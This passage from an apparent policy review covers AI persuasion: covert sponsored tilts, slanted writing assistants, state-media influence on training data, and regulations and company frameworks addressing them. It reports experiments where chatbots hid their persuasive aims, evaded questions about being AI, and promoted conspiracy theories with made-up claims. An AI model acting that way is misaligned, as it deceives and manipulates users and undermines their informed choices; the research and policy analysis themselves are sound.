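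That warning may have worked because it made ChatGPT seem like a political opponent, while the warning about the writing assistant said only that its suggestions were biased. People may also find it easier to resist a chatbot that openly argues with them than a writing assistant that finishes their sentences. Even the ChatGPT warning left almost three-quarters of the effect intact. It also made people more resistant to an accurate account of what economists think, so suspicion does not necessarily leave people better informed.

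### Hidden advertising

Advertising gives operators a direct financial reason to tilt a chatbot. The shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* show how disguising the tilt changes its effect. The researchers asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and randomly picked a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying the promoted books |
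|---|---|---|
| Placed them high in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who noticed no bias were given an accuracy score of zero. Among people who talked to the persuasive chatbot without a warning, 22.3% said they had noticed bias. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% did.

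Concealment roughly halved the chatbot's advantage over ordinary search, from 38.8 percentage points to 18.3. Even the hidden version worked much better than placing the same books at the top of a list. People had little at stake, though, since any of the books might have suited them.

Users can sometimes counteract a commercial tilt without noticing it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle instruction from the operator. A short user request for a table reduced such recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table makes prices easy to compare, but political arguments have no figure like price that a table could list.

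### Do subtle tilts do less?

The shopping experiment and the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues support the idea that a subtle tilt has less effect than a crude one. In the field experiment, brief, occasional arguments barely changed opinions. But the writing assistants show that a tilt can be effective and hard to notice when it affects something people are already working on. The assistants' immediate effect was close to that of one overt conversation in the field experiment, although the topics differed.

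How often a tilt appears also affects whether people notice it. An operator can make each answer less slanted and still reach every user who asks about the subject. Grok's instruction affected conversations about baseball, which exposed the instruction and did little to persuade baseball fans. A slant only in answers about taxes would attract less attention and still reach people who ask about taxes.

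Outside researchers can detect tilts that individual users cannot. Suppose a chatbot should favour each side equally often but favours one side in 55% of its answers. A user who asks ten questions would typically get five or six answers favouring that side, which looks like chance. A researcher who asks 2,000 questions would get about 1,100 instead of 1,000, and chance would almost never produce an excess that large.

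Such a test works only if the researcher asks about the right subject, can say what a balanced answer would be, and receives the same answers as ordinary users. An operator could tilt the system only for certain users, or only in the last week of a campaign. Refusals are especially easy to miss. Liu and colleagues point out that only the user who receives a refusal sees it, whereas outsiders can find and count deleted social media posts.

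### Does competition correct a tilt?

Competition discourages an obvious slant because users could leave. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who read the strong warning were slightly less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations. Rivals also make a tilt easier to detect. GPT and Grok gave opposite recommendations, so at least one of them is not neutral.

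But users have little reason to leave over a tilt they agree with. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people were also only a third as likely to notice a slant that matched their own opinion. Companies might keep those users by agreeing with them, and conservatives and liberals could end up using different chatbots. The tilts might then partly cancel out across the population, but each group would hear less from the other side.

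Competition is also weaker where every provider has to follow the same rules. In China, the law restricts all registered chatbots, so users can't avoid the restrictions by switching from one to another. In a freer market, users can compare providers, but few are likely to ask two chatbots the same question about, say, a pension reform.

### A shared tilt that nobody intended

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so their systems could all lean the same way without anyone planning it. Waight and colleagues traced how this can happen with Chinese state media. In a large public collection of training text, 3.1 million Chinese-language documents shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. They made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders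 or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company could not remove most of them by blocking those sites. To test the documents' effect, the researchers further trained the open model Llama 2 on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

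Commercial models show a similar pattern. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, and found that models gave more favourable answers about the government in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Some of this may reflect what people in those countries think. The researchers believe the influence has so far been unintentional, but warn that governments could now exploit it, as the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already seems to be trying to do.

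A shared lean may also exist in American politics. The Washington Post found left-leaning answers across models, as did several academic studies. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position on two little-known subjects. The chatbot may have been tilted, or people may have liked the policies once they understood them. But GPT and Grok gave opposite voting recommendations, so models do not lean the same way on every question.

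If all the major chatbots shared a tilt, comparing them with one another would not reveal it. Waight and colleagues found a tilt by asking the same model the same question in two languages, which works only when the tilt is stronger in one language.

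## Which safeguards answer which risk?

A safeguard can work as intended and still miss the danger if it assumes the wrong account of how AI influences people. Limits on human-like companions would not stop a plain chatbot from changing opinions by presenting many facts. A label that identifies an AI would not reveal whose interests the AI serves. Lawmakers and companies have acted on four different accounts of the danger, sometimes on more than one in the same law.

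| Assumed danger | Safeguards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like design | Limits on companion behaviour | China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services |
| Concealment | Disclosure and consent | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act; US rules on AI-voiced calls |
| False or manipulative content | Bans on manipulation; instructions to be accurate | Article 5 of the EU's AI Act |
| Operator control | Published instructions, audits, competition, company policies | xAI's publication of Grok's system prompts |

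### Limits on human-like design

China has gone furthest in regulating human-likeness itself. In April 2026 its internet regulator and four other departments issued interim measures on AI services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

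Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules article by article. Providers must not pander excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or manipulate users' emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and show users who seem dependent a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave.

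The rule on leaving has the best evidence, since manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people chatting with a test companion much longer. The rule on dependence has some support because friendlier versions of an AI produced more attachment in a four-week trial. But no experiment has shown that attachment makes people easier to persuade on other subjects, so these rules could reduce dependence without making anyone harder to persuade.

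The measures exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants and educational tools. This protects many useful products but leaves out a general chatbot that argues persuasively about pensions. The boundary may be hard to draw, because most people in the British trial who had used AI for emotional support had used a general-purpose chatbot. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They propose also considering users' mental condition.

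The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), so the threat of suspension probably matters more to a large company. The measures also forbid content that violates "socialist core values" or incites subversion. They limit companies' emotional influence over users but give the state more control over what an AI companion may say, which is a bad trade for anyone who considers the state more dangerous than the companies.

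California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, restricts design less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features", but not those used only for customer service or business operations (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). In July 2026 an Assembly committee approved SB 300, a bill to amend the law.

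According to the California Legislature's analysis *Senate Third Reading* (2025), SB 243 is meant to address "emotional manipulation risks", but the law does not ban emotional manipulation. It mainly requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, to respond safely to talk of suicide, and to give known minors extra protection. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, but these reports will cover suicidal thoughts, not whether the chatbots change what users believe or buy.

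Broad limits on friendliness could take away help that people want. People did more of a dull exercise when the robot Pepper expressed interest in their feelings, and dieters kept records for longer with a robot than with a computer. Rules against particular tactics, such as making a user feel guilty for leaving, would take away much less of this help.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

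The EU's disclosure duty applies to far more systems than the Chinese or Californian rules. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide interactive AI to design it so that people learn they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list chatbots, humanoid robots, AI companions, robotic pets and social media bots among the systems covered. They name "manipulation at scale" as one of the risks that disclosure should reduce.

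The duty is binding, but the guidelines are not. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, postponed their formal adoption until translations were ready.

Companies can omit the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, but the Commission would allow this only where an average user would have almost no doubt. One clear notice is usually enough, though companions and systems that give health or financial advice will probably need to repeat it. In the Commission's reading, a system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature. Gausen and colleagues propose a similar rule. Under the Commission's reading, the evasive answers that many models gave in the RealityTest experiments would be illegal in the EU.

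AI labels on policy messages barely changed how persuasive they were, so disclosure will probably do more to prevent fraud than to make AI less persuasive. Disclosure also reveals only that the speaker is a machine. Even if the chatbot in Velez and colleagues' field experiment had identified itself as an AI at the start of every conversation, its users would not have known it had been instructed to argue with them.

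Under the guidelines, an AI agent acting on someone's behalf should also tell the people it contacts both that it is artificial and whom it represents. A similar rule for persuasive chatbots would give users information directly relevant to how far they should trust the arguments.

The guidelines exclude recommender systems and autocomplete from the duty to disclose. Yet some of the best evidence of unnoticed influence comes from writing assistants that suggested slanted phrases. Users normally know that software is finishing the sentence, so a notice would add little unless it also revealed the slant.

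Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. According to the European Commission (2026), systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks might help platforms find posts by AI swarms, but an operator running its own copy of an open model could leave them out. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but they would do little to deter a covert group that regulators cannot identify.

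In the United States, disclosure duties come mostly from state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes New York's companion chatbot law and California's SB 243 as among the first state laws of this kind. Another California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Because it requires proof of intent to mislead, it is easier to evade than a general duty to disclose.

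### Consent before an AI calls

A consent rule limits how many people an AI reaches, so it can reduce the AI's effect on public opinion even if each conversation stays as persuasive. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers therefore need the same consent for AI-voiced calls as for other artificial-voice calls (Lerman Senter). Later that year the FCC (2024) proposed also requiring callers to disclose when a call is AI-generated.

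On 31 August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC for an exemption that would let callers use artificial or prerecorded voices, including AI-generated ones, for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent (FCC, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver*, 2026). The FCC took comments until 5 October and replies until 19 October. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the petition as pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, and the FCC does not seem to have published a decision since.

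The group's main argument is free expression. Its president, David McIntosh, argues in ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) that a call to a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as a message about a parcel, which the FCC already treats more leniently. But someone waiting for a parcel has usually given the seller a phone number and wants the information, whereas most voters have not asked a campaign to call. The group also says that AI voices would help campaigns reach voters in more languages.

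Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Opponents point to the 2024 call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. Other federal and state laws would still prohibit some deceptive calls under an exemption, but regulators would lose a simpler ground for punishing them, because they can establish a lack of consent without proving that a message was false. Two men behind prerecorded calls that frightened voters in majority-Black areas in 2020 were fined about $5.1 million under the telephone law.

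Campaigns can avoid a rule about voices by texting voters instead, with a person sending the first message and an AI handling the replies. The FCC's September notice also asks for comments on a petition by Joe Shields, who wants the FCC to treat a system as an autodialler if a person merely clicks "send" on thousands of texts an hour. If the FCC agreed, much of this texting could require consent too. A consent rule for calls and texts would still not apply to chatbots that users open themselves.

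### A ban on harmful manipulation

The EU also bans some manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission notes that following the disclosure rules is no defence, so a chatbot can be illegal even if it is clearly labelled as AI.

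These conditions fit fraud better than they fit mass persuasion. A chatbot that lied to a pensioner until they handed over their savings would probably meet all of them. A chatbot that moved a million voters by half a point each, mostly by leaving out the other side's arguments, might meet none, because each voter could still make an informed decision and would suffer little harm. The law also covers harm to groups, but a regulator would have to show that a small shift across a population was significant and that the AI had caused it.

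Lowering the threshold far enough to ban selective emphasis could also ban most political speech. Campaigners, charities and doctors all try to change decisions, often by appealing to emotion, and philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins.

### Telling a model to be accurate

Accuracy is easier to define than manipulation, and experiments provide good evidence that requiring it helps. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The researchers let the chatbots invent evidence, except in the experiment on accuracy.

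| Model | Average change in belief when told to promote the theory | Average change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The accuracy instruction made GPT-4o about three-fifths less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly changed how well it argued against them. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The researchers recruited separate groups for the two experiments instead of randomly assigning people to an instruction, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

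Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory but did not. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it was without the accuracy rule.

Much of that remaining effect probably came from true statements that the model arranged misleadingly. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations under the accuracy rule, belief in the theories rose by about 5 points. Checking each claim would not catch, for example, a chatbot that correctly tells someone that governments have run secret medical experiments and lets the person conclude that a vaccine programme is another.

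The instruction also helps only if the operator includes it, and someone trying to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out. Developers would therefore have to train accuracy into the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to work this way. When Costello and colleagues told it to promote a theory, it tried in 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Belief in it fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of their conversations.

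Training a model to refuse every unpopular accusation could protect the guilty, because some accusations of conspiracy are true. The fact-checking in these experiments rated about 2% of the theories as true. Chinese models' refusals show how a government can use the same ability to suppress accurate criticism.

Corrections worked very well in the first experiment. People who had talked to the pro-conspiracy chatbot were told that it had misled them, then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had heard. A covert operator would not send one, and journalists who rebut a rumour in general terms cannot see what a chatbot told each user in private.

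In the final experiment, people were more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted one, that proportion rose by only 8 or 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs from chatbots may spread less than corrections do. But the posts were hypothetical, and people may be less careful in a private message to a friend.

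### Checks on the operator

Publishing a chatbot's system prompt would reveal the kind of instruction that made standard GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories. As with Grok's published prompts, though, outsiders would have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use. Companies can also fairly object that prompts contain commercial secrets, and that publishing detailed safety instructions helps people evade them.

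An outside auditor with access to the company's systems could check the real prompt, the training and the choice of sources without publishing anything. Auditors could also check whether ordinary users get the same answers as researchers, and whether the chatbot behaves differently in the week before an election. Their value depends on who appoints them. Under China's measures, providers assess their own services and provincial regulators review the reports each year. This may help to find unsafe companion chatbots, but it is unlikely to correct a bias that the government requires.

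Competition lets users switch to another model if they notice that one is slanted. It also helps people who want a dishonest persuader, since anyone GPT-5.2 refused could have turned to one of the three other models in the experiment.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken different approaches to persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the severe risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead address persuasion by setting out how its models should behave in its Model Spec, restricting their use for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

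The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focused on weapons and automated AI research and set no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic addresses manipulation in other documents. Its usage policy restricts deceptive election activity, and the constitution it published in January 2026 instructs its Claude models to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments.

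These policies were a poor guide to how the models behaved in Costello and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework, but its model was the one that mostly refused. DeepMind had a threshold for manipulation, but its Gemini 3 Pro usually complied, and 88.6% of its pro-conspiracy claims were false. Claude Opus 4.6 complied even more often, and 40.7% of its claims were false. One experiment with one set of instructions is not enough to rank the companies, and later models may behave differently. DeepMind's threshold also concerns severe harm, and a conversation about chemtrails would not reach it.

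A company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and these policies deal mainly with what customers and models might do. They offer less protection against a company that biases its own chatbot, since a small slant in everyday answers about tax could fall far below any threshold for severe harm.
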